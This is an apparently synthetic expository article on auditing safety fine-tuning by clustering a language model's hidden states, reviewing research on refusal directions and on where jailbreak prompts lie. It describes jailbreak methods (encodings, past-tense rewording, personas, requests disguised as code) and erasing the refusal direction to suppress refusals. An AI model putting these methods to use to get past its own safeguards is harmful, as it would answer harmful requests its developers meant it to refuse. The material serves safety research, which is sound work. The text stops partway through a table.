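# Clustering a language model's hidden states to find request types its safety fine-tuning missed

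## Safety fine-tuning, hidden states and missed request types

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, then on examples of instructions and good replies. Along the way they also train it to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety fine-tuning. This training uses examples too, and no set of examples can include every way a person might ask for something harmful. Some kinds of harmful request may be unlike anything in the safety data, and the model may answer them.

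One way to look for request types that safety fine-tuning missed is to cluster the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Prompts that are similar in topic, language or wording tend to produce similar hidden states. An auditor can collect the hidden states of many prompts, use an algorithm to group them by closeness alone, and then search the groups for harmful requests that the safety data left out. Nobody has to name the groups in advance, so the search may find types of harmful request that the compilers of a list of harm categories didn't think of.

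### How a prompt becomes hidden states

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, usually called an MLP, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps as

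$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ as it enters layer $l$. That vector is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model of 32 layers has 640 of them, and each is long: in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, a hidden state is 4,096 numbers, which *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) feeds to a classifier that predicts whether a prompt is harmful. After the top layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next word of the reply comes from those probabilities.

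Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the entire prompt. In a chat model, the last few tokens are usually markers that the software adds after the user's text to show that a reply should begin. Many studies read the hidden state there, though researchers have to choose which layer and position to use.

Information about a model's reply appears in its early layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a separate readout for each layer of eight models. The token that the model would finally favour was already the leading candidate at about 20% of positions in the first layers. This rose to 35% roughly a fifth of the way through the layers, at the end of the first of three phases they describe. A hidden state from the middle layers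 therefore contains some information about the coming reply as well as the prompt, which makes it interesting to anyone studying refusal.

### How a model learns to refuse

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides training into three stages: pre-training on general text, instruction fine-tuning, and safety fine-tuning. Developers do not always separate the last two, but the distinction is useful because, before safety fine-tuning, an instruction-tuned model will try to carry out any instruction it can.

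The plainest form of safety fine-tuning is supervised. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^p$: a refusal if the prompt is harmful, a helpful answer if it is harmless. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over the safety dataset $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^p)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y^p\big)$$

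Here $f_\theta$ is the model and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives the preferred response a high probability. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because without them the model could achieve a low loss by refusing every request.

Preference training adds a less preferred response $y^l$ to each example, such as a compliant answer to a harmful request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between responses and then train the language model towards high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and works on the pairs themselves. Jain and colleagues write its objective as

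$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^p) - \ell_\theta(y^p)\big] - \gamma\big[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l) - \ell_\theta(y^l)\big]\Big)$$

in which $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the loss under the model as it stood before this stage, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose both weights are 1. At the start the two models are identical, both brackets are zero, and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. If training then lowers the loss on the refusal from 3 to 1 and raises the loss on the compliant answer from 1 to 4, the brackets become 2 and −3, the total is 5, and $\sigma(5)$ is about 0.99. The objective rewards both movements, towards the refusal and away from the compliant answer.

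Each method uses the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$ to teach the model when to refuse. How the model responds to a harmful request unlike any of those prompts depends on how far this training generalizes.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The idea that safety data is too narrow for the model it protects goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, and the paper proposes two explanations for why jailbreaks work.

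Under *competing objectives*, a prompt can make the model's training to follow instructions and produce likely text conflict with its training to be safe. Under *mismatched generalization*, the model gained an ability in pre-training, such as reading an unusual format, that safety training did not cover. The model understands a request that relies on this ability and answers it without applying what it learned about refusing.

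The researchers tested 32 harmful prompts from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the companies deliberately tried to make their own models misbehave. Claude v1.3 refused all of the unaltered prompts, and GPT-4 refused 94%. To test competing objectives, the researchers added an instruction to begin the reply with an agreeable phrase. GPT-4 then complied with 22% of the harmful requests, compared with 6% when it was told to begin with a neutral greeting. To test mismatched generalization, they rewrote the prompts in a standard computer encoding and asked for encoded replies, and GPT-4 complied with 34%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoded text, so GPT-4's greater ability had made it more vulnerable to this attack.

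Combinations of attacks worked far better than single ones, and an attacker who could choose the best of 28 attacks for each prompt succeeded on all 32 prompts against both GPT-4 and Claude. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it on that type, but it remained vulnerable to other types. These models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still attributes such failures to overfitting on a limited set of safety examples. Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for their explanation, however, because neither company had published its safety data.

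When a model's training data is public, researchers can count how many examples it contains of each request type. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Training stage (Olmo 3 Instruct) | Total | Safety prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.9 trillion tokens | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 prompts | 110,295 | 5.1% |
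| Preference training (DPO) | 259,922 prompts | 26,671 | 10.3% |

If each supervised safety example ran to 500 tokens, the whole set would come to some 55 million tokens, or about one for every 100,000 in pre-training. All of the safety prompts come from three public datasets. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe, describes those datasets as focused on misuse, such as dangerous capabilities and toxic text, whereas its own training documents dealt with deception and power-seeking by AI systems. Jain and colleagues point out that safety datasets are generally in English, even when the model can process many other languages.

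A small dataset doesn't necessarily leave gaps, though. A hundred thousand examples might be enough if refusal generalizes easily to cases outside the data, as it sometimes does.

### Covered or not, refused or not

A request type is a family of prompts that share a topic, a language, a format or a way of asking. Harmful request types can differ in whether the safety data contains similar examples (coverage) and in whether the model usually refuses or usually answers.

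A harmless example can illustrate the four combinations. Suppose a bookshop trains its assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The training examples are direct questions about the culprit and requests for a full summary, all in English and all about novels.

| | The assistant usually refuses | The assistant usually answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | *Covered and refused.* A customer asks in English who the murderer is. | *Covered and answered.* A customer asks for a full summary. The data contains refusals of this, but other training has rewarded complete summaries, and the assistant gives one, murderer included. |
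| **Uncovered** | *Uncovered and refused.* A customer asks how a detective film ends. The data has no films, but the lesson carries over. | *Uncovered and answered.* A customer asks in Welsh who the murderer is, and the assistant replies with the name. |

Only the Welsh question is a missed request type. Its absence from the safety data is at least a plausible reason for the failure, and adding examples could plausibly fix it. The film question is also a coverage gap, but it causes no trouble, so collecting more examples of it is unnecessary. The summary is a refusal gap, possibly a serious one, but the safety data did cover that type of request. More examples of the same sort might not help, because the cause lies in what the rest of the training rewards.

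Real models also provide examples of the other cells. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's post-training data contains several examples that teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, which leads to the *covered and answered* cell. An auditor who counted similar prompts without reading the responses would conclude that the data covered those requests well.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of *uncovered and refused*. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political persuasion and gave it no refusal examples on other subjects. On three general benchmarks of harmful requests, the average share of unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. The model had already responded safely about three times in four, so the training extended an existing tendency to refuse. Refusals also rose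 from 2% to 74% on a test set of 250 safe prompts, many containing alarming words. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it has to be counted separately because the four cells above cover only harmful requests.

In the same work, the researchers found that gaps can form by accident. They had the model write its own refusals for the training set and discarded any prompt for which it failed to produce one. With a single attempt per prompt, they lost 8,009 prompts (19.88% of the pool), which may well have been the hardest and most useful. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced the loss to 79 prompts.

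The clearest candidate for *uncovered and answered* is harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports that several leading models of the time answered many such requests. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of these questions removed the weakness on held-out test requests. The original training data was secret, so its lack of past-tense examples is inferred from the success of this fine-tuning. The inference is reasonable, but it is hard to place a request type in the lower row without seeing the data.

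A harmful request in an unusual encoding counts as covered by the fine-tuning data when prompts are compared by topic, but not when they are compared by format. The formal definitions of coverage differ in how they measure this similarity.

### The refusal direction

The columns are easier, since an auditor can run the model and count refusals. Hidden states offer a second view of the same behaviour. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the hidden states at a given layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

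$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} x(t), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length $\lVert r \rVert$ leaves a vector of length 1, the normalised direction.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful prompts have hidden states (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two harmless ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). We measure how far a prompt lies along this direction by multiplying the matching coordinates of its hidden state and $\hat{r}$, then adding the products. For (4, 6), this gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2. The other harmful prompt scores 6.8, and the harmless ones score 2.2 and 1.8.

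So far this direction only separates harmful from harmless prompts. It is called the *refusal direction* because changing hidden states along it changes whether a model refuses. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction by subtracting each hidden state's component along it. In the example, this takes (4, 6) to (−0.32, 0.24), which has a score of zero. Across 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless ones. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

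The choice of prompts to average affects how an audit treats missed request types, which consist of harmful requests that the model answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formula as Arditi and colleagues, but it takes the average for refused prompts and subtracts the average for answered ones. This puts missed requests in the second average, whereas Arditi and colleagues' version puts them in the first.

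A single direction also discards much of the information in a hidden state. Suppose the example had a fifth prompt, at (10, −5). Its score would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 2.0, exactly the harmless average, so anyone using only the score would group it with the harmless prompts. The full vector shows that it is far from all four of the other prompts, the nearest of which is 8.6 units away.

### Grouping prompts without labels

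Clustering algorithms use the whole vector. *K-means* needs the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster. With $k$ = 2 and starting centres at (4, 6) and (3, 0), the first assignment separates the four original prompts into the harmful pair and the harmless pair. The centres settle at (5, 5) and (2, 1), the same averages as before, but found without labels. K-means must assign every point to a cluster, so starting from those centres, the fifth prompt, at (10, −5), joins the harmless pair and stays there. Different starting centres can leave the fifth prompt alone and the other four together, which gives a lower sum of squared distances to the centres, the quantity k-means tries to minimize. With $k$ = 3, the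 fifth prompt can have its own cluster, but an auditor looking for unknown request types can't know the right $k$ beforehand.

*Density-based clustering* looks for crowded regions and determines the number of clusters from the data. In DBSCAN, the best-known version, the user sets a radius and a minimum count. A point with at least that many points within the radius, including itself, is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster, any other point within the radius of a core point joins that core point's cluster, and the algorithm labels the rest as noise. With a radius of 3 and a minimum of 2, the example yields the harmful pair, the harmless pair, and (10, −5) as noise. With a radius of 5, the two pairs merge. The user therefore has to guess a scale instead of a number of clusters. HDBSCAN, a later variant, relies less on that guess because it examines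 many radii and keeps the clusters that persist. The noise label suits strange prompts, but if a missed request type has only a handful of prompts in the collection, the algorithm may label them as noise too.

An auditor may be able to use clusters formed without labels to find requests that the safety data doesn't cover and the model answers. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) offers some support for this, having found that jailbreaks of the same type shift the hidden state in similar ways, enough to form visible groups. Clusters only show which prompts have similar hidden states, so the auditor has to compare a cluster's prompts with the safety data to judge coverage, and run the model on them to count refusals. These measurements are informative only if the missed requests are grouped together, largely apart from requests the model refuses. If a cluster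 of a thousand prompts contained thirty missed requests and the model refused the rest, its refusal rate would be 97% and it would look safe.

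## Where refused, answered and jailbreak prompts sit in the hidden states

Researchers can't easily check whether missed requests cluster separately from refused ones when a model's safety data is secret. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a small artificial language, training a model on it, and deliberately leaving some requests out of the safety fine-tuning.

### A safety dataset with a known gap

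Many instructions combine a task with something to perform it on, such as "design" and "a bicycle". In the artificial language, *task tokens* represent the tasks and *text tokens* represent the material. Each task token replaces every symbol of the text with another, following a fixed one-to-one table. One task might move each letter forward one place in the alphabet, and another might move it two places. Applying both tasks to *cab* would give *fde*. Each input in the experiment had two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens. The text tokens came from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds strings by random choices.

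Whether an input counted as unsafe depended on the combination of task and text, just as designing a bomb is harmful but designing a bicycle or explaining the history of bombs is not. The researchers divided the grammar's texts into two groups. Eight of the ten tasks were safe with texts from the first group, but only two were safe with texts from the second. Safety fine-tuning taught the model to answer every unsafe input with a meaningless *null* token, which stands for a refusal.

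The language had twelve task tokens, but the safety data used only ten. The model had learned the two held-out tokens in earlier training, and each performed the same replacement as one of the ten. An unsafe request with a held-out token was therefore like a request from the safety data translated into a language that the data didn't include.

The model had about three million parameters in six layers. The researchers tried three kinds of safety fine-tuning on it: supervised training, DPO, and *unlearning*, which lowers the loss on the preferred response while raising it on the unwanted one. They attacked each version in three ways. One attack used a held-out task token. The other two imitated competing objectives, by pairing a safe task with an unsafe one or by mixing text from the two groups. The table gives the share of output tokens for which the model refused when given ordinary unsafe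 inputs, and the share for which it carried out the task when attacked.

| Safety fine-tuning | Ordinary unsafe input, refused | Held-out task token, answered | Mixed text, answered | Mixed tasks, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 88.1% |
| DPO | 99.6% | 96.1% | 97.2% | 31.5% |
| Unlearning | 99.9% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 27.1% |

After DPO, mixed-text attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time and mixed-task attacks 31.5%, though both rely on competing objectives. The training method mattered a great deal for mixed tasks but hardly at all for the held-out token, which succeeded at least 92.3% of the time in all six training runs (three methods at two learning rates). Requests with a held-out token are a missed request type by construction. Mixed text may have worked so well for a similar reason, since the safety data never combined the two groups of text.

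### What safety fine-tuning changed

To find out why these attacks worked, Jain and colleagues compared the model's weights before and after safety fine-tuning. They concentrated on the first matrix in each layer's MLP, which turns a vector of 192 numbers into one of 768. If $W_{\mathrm{IT}}$ is this matrix after instruction fine-tuning, $W_{\mathrm{ST}}$ is the matrix after safety fine-tuning, and $\Delta W$ is the difference, then for any input vector $a$

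$$W_{\mathrm{ST}}\,a = W_{\mathrm{IT}}\,a + \Delta W a$$

Safety fine-tuning added a term to the output of $W_{\mathrm{IT}}$. The term was almost perpendicular to everything $W_{\mathrm{IT}}$ could produce. Inputs for which this term was large therefore moved to a new part of the space, while other inputs stayed roughly where they were.

In the simplest case, the extra term is $\Delta W a = 5\,(v \cdot a)\,u$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1. If $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), an input at (0.6, 0.8) matches it exactly, so the extra term moves the input 5 units along $u$. An input at (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to $v$, so the extra term is zero. The real $\Delta W$ had several such directions. It moved unsafe inputs, as in the first example, but had little effect on safe inputs or on successful attacks, including those with a held-out token. The model had learned a change that would have made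 it refuse these attacks, but they barely triggered it.

The researchers tested this explanation by scaling $\Delta W$. Multiplying it by more than 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss on safe inputs, but the models trained with DPO or unlearning did not benefit in this way.

Safety fine-tuning also made the unsafe group long and thin. After DPO, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs in the last layer, compared with 12% among safe inputs. K-means works best on round groups and may split a long one in two.

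### Where the left-out requests landed

To measure where each input lay, the researchers compared its distances from two averages:

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_S \rVert$$

Here $a(x)$ is the vector inside the MLP, averaged over positions from the last text token onwards, and $\mu_U$ and $\mu_S$ are the averages for unsafe and safe inputs. (This vector is not itself a hidden state, but using the MLP's output, which the layer adds to the hidden state, gave similar results.) $\tau$ is negative when an input lies nearer the unsafe average and positive when it lies nearer the safe one. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful average was (5, 5) and the harmless average was (2, 1). The harmful prompt at (4, 6) is 1.4 units from the harmful average and 5.4 from the harmless one, so its $\tau$ is −4.0.

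Safe and unsafe inputs separated clearly in the deeper layers, more so with DPO or unlearning than with supervised training. When the researchers replaced the unsafe inputs with successful attacks, the gap shrank, especially for the held-out token and mixed text. In another test, they optimised between one and ten vectors to make the model comply and appended them to the input. The more vectors they added, the closer the attacked inputs came to the safe ones.

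But a request can have a positive $\tau$ without looking safe. The stray prompt at (10, −5) is far from both groups, yet its $\tau$ is +1.2 because it is 11.2 units from the harmful average and 10 from the harmless one. Requests that safety fine-tuning missed could in principle form a separate, distant group and still have a positive $\tau$.

The researchers ran k-means with two clusters, starting from two randomly chosen inputs, and checked whether the clusters matched the true labels. In the later layers, k-means separated the safe and unsafe inputs well. When attacks replaced the ordinary unsafe inputs, it had difficulty separating them from the safe ones. If the attacks had formed a tight, distant group, k-means would usually have found it, so they probably lay among the safe inputs.

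An auditor who looks for a separate cluster of missed requests may therefore find nothing, because the requests could be scattered among harmless ones that the model answers in the same way. More clusters or a density-based method might still reveal them, since the experiment tried only two clusters. The artificial language also made the task unusually hard, because a held-out token had exactly the same function as a familiar one. A real request in a neglected language differs from its English version in nearly every token.

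Jain and colleagues checked part of this on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions of the same task-and-object form. Safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters in the chat versions but not in the versions that were only pre-trained. This supports the first half of the account, that fine-tuning creates a refused cluster. The tests didn't include requests known to be missing from the safety data, so the evidence for the second half comes only from the small model.

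### A closed region of refused prompts

In a real model, jailbreaks sometimes lie apart from harmless prompts. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) mapped 32,507 prompts in Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, using the hidden state of each prompt's last token. They compared harmless prompts, harmful prompts that failed to get a harmful answer, and successful jailbreaks made with seven attack methods. They drew the maps with multidimensional scaling, which places points on a page while preserving the original distances between them as closely as possible.

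The hidden states of refused harmful prompts clustered in one region, though those of harmless prompts overlapped it in most layers. Less than 40% of the jailbreak prompts' hidden states fell inside the harmful region. Gao and colleagues call the edge of this region the *safety boundary*. They describe it as closed, so a harmful request would escape refusal if its hidden state moved far enough in any direction, including one that also led away from the harmless prompts.

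In the maps of the low layers, jailbreaks were widely scattered outside the boundary. In the middle layers they moved closer to the harmless prompts, and in the deep layers they formed tighter clusters that partly overlapped the harmful region.

To test the idea of a closed boundary, the researchers pushed the hidden states of harmful prompts a distance $r$ in a random direction. Without a push, the model blocked more than 99% of the requests. This rate fell as $r$ grew, dropping sharply over a narrow range (between 10 and 20 at the first layer). In deeper layers, the sharpest drop came at larger distances. A single refusal direction doesn't easily explain these results, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random push of length 20 typically moves a point only about $20/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.3$ units along any one fixed direction.

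Random pushes may just damage the model, though. Ball and colleagues used random vectors as a control in their own experiments, and these sometimes produced cut-off answers that didn't address the question. When they added a random vector to harmful requests, the attack succeeded 18.57% of the time on a later version of Vicuna-7B and never on Qwen1.5 14B. The drop in blocked requests is therefore only moderate evidence for a boundary, and its size probably depends on the model.

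A defence built on the boundary gives more direct evidence. Gao and colleagues compressed extreme values in the hidden states until all of the jailbreaks fell inside the harmful region. The share of attacks that Vicuna-7B blocked then rose from 4% to 100% for attacks that used an optimised string of characters, but only from 6% to 44% for attacks from AutoDAN, which writes readable jailbreaks automatically. Moving a prompt into the harmful region therefore often restored refusal, but not always.

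### Small samples and different comparison sets

Gao and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements about jailbreaks to small samples, often of about 100 prompts per type. They repeated two earlier analyses with more data. In one, most jailbreaks had originally lain beside harmless prompts, but in the larger sample about half lay with harmful ones. In the other, jailbreaks lay beside the harmless prompts when there were 60 prompts per type, but apart from both the harmless and harmful prompts when there were 500. These results cast doubt on both original plots, but the position of the jailbreaks still differed between the two larger samples.

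Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because a prompt's hidden state doesn't depend on how many other prompts are plotted. Adding prompts does change the variety of the sample and the axes of the plot. Both analyses used principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses the axes along which the plotted points vary most, so new points can change where the old ones appear.

The choice of harmless prompts has a similar effect. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted seven families of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B against four sets of harmless prompts, including school mathematics problems and general instructions. The families spread over several regions, some of which overlapped the harmless prompts, and the arrangement changed with the harmless set. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that features based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, distinguished harmful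 prompts less well from harmless prompts on sensitive subjects than from routine requests. An audit that compares harmful prompts only with mathematics questions will therefore make them look more distinctive than they are.

Two-dimensional plots can also exaggerate overlap, because groups that cross in the plot may still be separable in the full space. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained linear classifiers on 3,600 prompts and tested them on 400 others. The classifiers recognised harmful prompts with 76% accuracy in shallow layers and up to 93% in later ones. This weakens the conclusion that a flat boundary can't separate harmful and harmless prompts, though it doesn't contradict the maps of Vicuna-7B. Auditors should run clustering algorithms on the full hidden state, or on a reduced version that keeps many dimensions, and treat two-dimensional plots as illustrations.

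### Attack types and the missing pair

The visible groups of jailbreaks mentioned earlier came from a calculation that an auditor usually can't repeat. Ball and colleagues took 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak, and analysed the types that worked best on each of four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state of each jailbreak prompt at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer. Then they subtracted the hidden state of the same request without the jailbreak:

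$$\Delta a = a_{\text{jailbreak}} - a_{\text{plain}}$$

In a PCA plot of these differences, prompts with the same type of jailbreak formed a group. This was true even for optimised strings that make no sense to a person and differ from one prompt to the next. On the two Vicuna models, related types, such as different persona attacks or different style instructions, were also close together. The pattern was weaker on Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

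The subtraction removes much of what the request is about. Suppose plain requests on two topics have hidden states at (1, 1) and (9, 1), jailbreak P adds (0, 2), and jailbreak Q adds (2, 0).

| | Hidden state with P | Hidden state with Q | Difference for P | Difference for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First topic | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Second topic | (9, 3) | (11, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

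The differences split perfectly into two groups, one for each jailbreak. In the raw hidden states, the two prompts about the first topic are 2.8 units apart and the two prompts with jailbreak P are 8 units apart, so a clustering algorithm would group the prompts by topic. It would group them by jailbreak instead if the jailbreaks moved the hidden states much further than the topics did.

An auditor looking for unknown request types has only the raw hidden states. Subtracting the hidden state of a prompt's plain version requires knowing which part of the prompt is the jailbreak, and a missed request type defined by its topic has no such part. The clusters found by Ball and colleagues show that hidden states contain information about the type of attack, but not whether an algorithm could find it among all the variation in topic, length and style.

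The average difference for each jailbreak type formed a *jailbreak vector*, and these vectors all pointed in partly similar directions, most with a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Subtracting one type's vector while the model was running stopped most successful jailbreaks of other types. On Vicuna 13B, subtracting a jailbreak vector left between 0% and about 13% of the attacks working, compared with 66% for a random vector. If unknown attacks also partly share this direction, their hidden states may lie closer together than their wording suggests.

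Part of the common component may be a loss of apparent harmfulness. Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness direction by comparing each harmful question with a harmless rewrite that kept most of its words. Successful jailbreaks scored lower on this direction at the end of the instruction, especially on Vicuna 13B and much less on MPT 7B. But the size of the drop didn't predict success. Hiding a request among writing exercises lowered the score more than most other methods did, but worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A persona attack that succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B seemed to lower it less. So a model can answer a request even when its hidden states still represent the request as harmful.

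### Two directions at the prompt and in the reply

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated attacks by how they affect harmfulness and refusal. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at a marker just after it, because the two are easier to tell apart at different positions. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for each direction, then scored three classes of successful jailbreaks on both. The table shows their results at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

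| Prompts | Harmfulness at the prompt | Refusal at the prompt | Position during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | High | High | High on both directions |
| Persona attacks | High | Low | With the harmful group |
| Attacks that rewrite the request | Negative | High | With the harmful group |
| Requests disguised as code | Low | Low | A separate region, moderate on both |
| Harmless requests | Low | Low | Low on both directions |

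For the last column, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the reply and computed new directions there. To get examples of harmful replies to requests the model would normally refuse, they erased its refusal direction. Persona and rewriting attacks, which had looked different at the prompt, joined the harmful group once the model started to answer. Requests disguised as code moved away from the harmless group but never reached the harmful one.

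These results are hard to explain with any single description of where jailbreaks lie. At the prompt, disguised code fits the account of Jain and colleagues, in which successful attacks resemble safe inputs, but persona attacks don't, because their harmfulness score stays high. Chua and colleagues argue that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing one or both directions at the prompt, but with rewriting attacks the refusal score was high and the model answered anyway. Either a high score at that layer isn't enough to cause a refusal, or the refusal direction measures something besides refusal.

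The researchers also used the two directions in a training method, HARC, which teaches the model to produce high scores on both for harmful prompts and replies, and low scores for harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of rewriting attacks fell from 47% to 6%, but the rate for disguised code fell only from 35% to 29%. After training, persona and rewriting attacks had moved into the harmful group, while disguised code stayed among the harmless prompts. HARC strengthens signals that are already present, and disguised code produced almost none. Adding DPO training to HARC reduced the success rate of disguised code to 6%.

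An auditor who used only these two scores would miss harmful requests disguised as code. The full hidden state probably contains clear evidence that a prompt is written as code, since the model has to process it. Clustering on the full vector might group these disguised requests with harmless programming questions, and the auditor would still have to search that group for the harmful ones.

### What layer, position and model explain

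The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| Study | Model | What the researchers compared | Where jailbreaks lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Artificial language, 3 million parameters | Vectors inside the MLP, from the last text token onwards | Near safe inputs |
| Gao and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Hidden state of the last token, all layers | Mostly outside the harmful region |
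| Ball and colleagues | Four chat models, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Differences between paired prompts, middle layer | In groups by attack type |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B | Scores on two directions, at the prompt and in the reply | In different places for different attacks |
| Dang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Updates from layer 12, averaged over the first eight steps of the reply | In several regions, some overlapping harmless prompts |

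Layer depth explains some of the disagreement, since researchers who each looked at a single layer could easily reach opposite conclusions. On Vicuna-7B, jailbreaks were close to harmless prompts in the middle layers and partly overlapped the harmful region in the deep ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a similar change, with successful jailbreaks between the harmful and harmless groups at layer 5 and within the harmful group by layer 15. But in the artificial language, successful attacks stayed near safe inputs even in the deepest layers, so depth doesn't explain why that result differs from the others.

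Token position matters most for disguised code, whose hidden states are close to those of harmless prompts before the reply starts but separate from them during it. Position also makes the plots by Dang and colleagues hard to compare with the maps of Vicuna-7B, because the plots show the start of the reply and the maps show the end of the prompt. It can't explain why the results of Gao and colleagues differ from those of Chua and colleagues, since both sets come from the prompt.

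The results also vary by model. Harmfulness scores fell much less on MPT 7B than on Vicuna 13B, and the replies to disguised code scored negative for refusal in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B but near zero on Qwen-2.5-7B. Vicuna-7B is an awkward choice for studying safety fine-tuning because its developers gave it no specific safety training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such models have unclear safety boundaries. A map of Vicuna-7B's hidden states may show more about how a model represents harmful text in general than about what safety training covered.

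Some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same layer, position and model, including whether jailbreaks resemble harmless prompts or form regions of their own. Comparing distances to two averages or scores on two directions can't settle this, because both methods discard most of the hidden state. A better test would be to find each jailbreak's nearest neighbours in the full space and count how many are harmless prompts, refused prompts or other jailbreaks.

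Results about jailbreaks also may not apply to missed request types. People design jailbreaks to defeat refusal, while a missed request may be a plain question on a subject or in a language that safety training neglected. The jailbreaks tested on real models included translations and unusual formats, but the researchers had no record of whether the safety data contained similar examples. Only the experiment with the artificial language had a known gap. To learn where missed requests lie in a real model, someone would have to repeat that experiment at full size by removing one request type from a public safety dataset, training a model on the rest, and locating the removed requests in its hidden states.

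## Measuring whether training data covers a request

When researchers remove a request type from a safety dataset, they know which requests fall in the resulting gap. Auditors usually have no such experiment to rely on, so they must decide how similar a training example has to be to a request to count as covering that request. Researchers use "coverage" for at least five measurements, some of which don't describe training data.

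| Measure | What needs covering | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Entries on a list of harms | Training examples with that label |
| Nearest-neighbour coverage | Prompts in a reference pool | Training examples close to them |
| SAE feature coverage | Safety-related features inside the model | Training examples that activate them |
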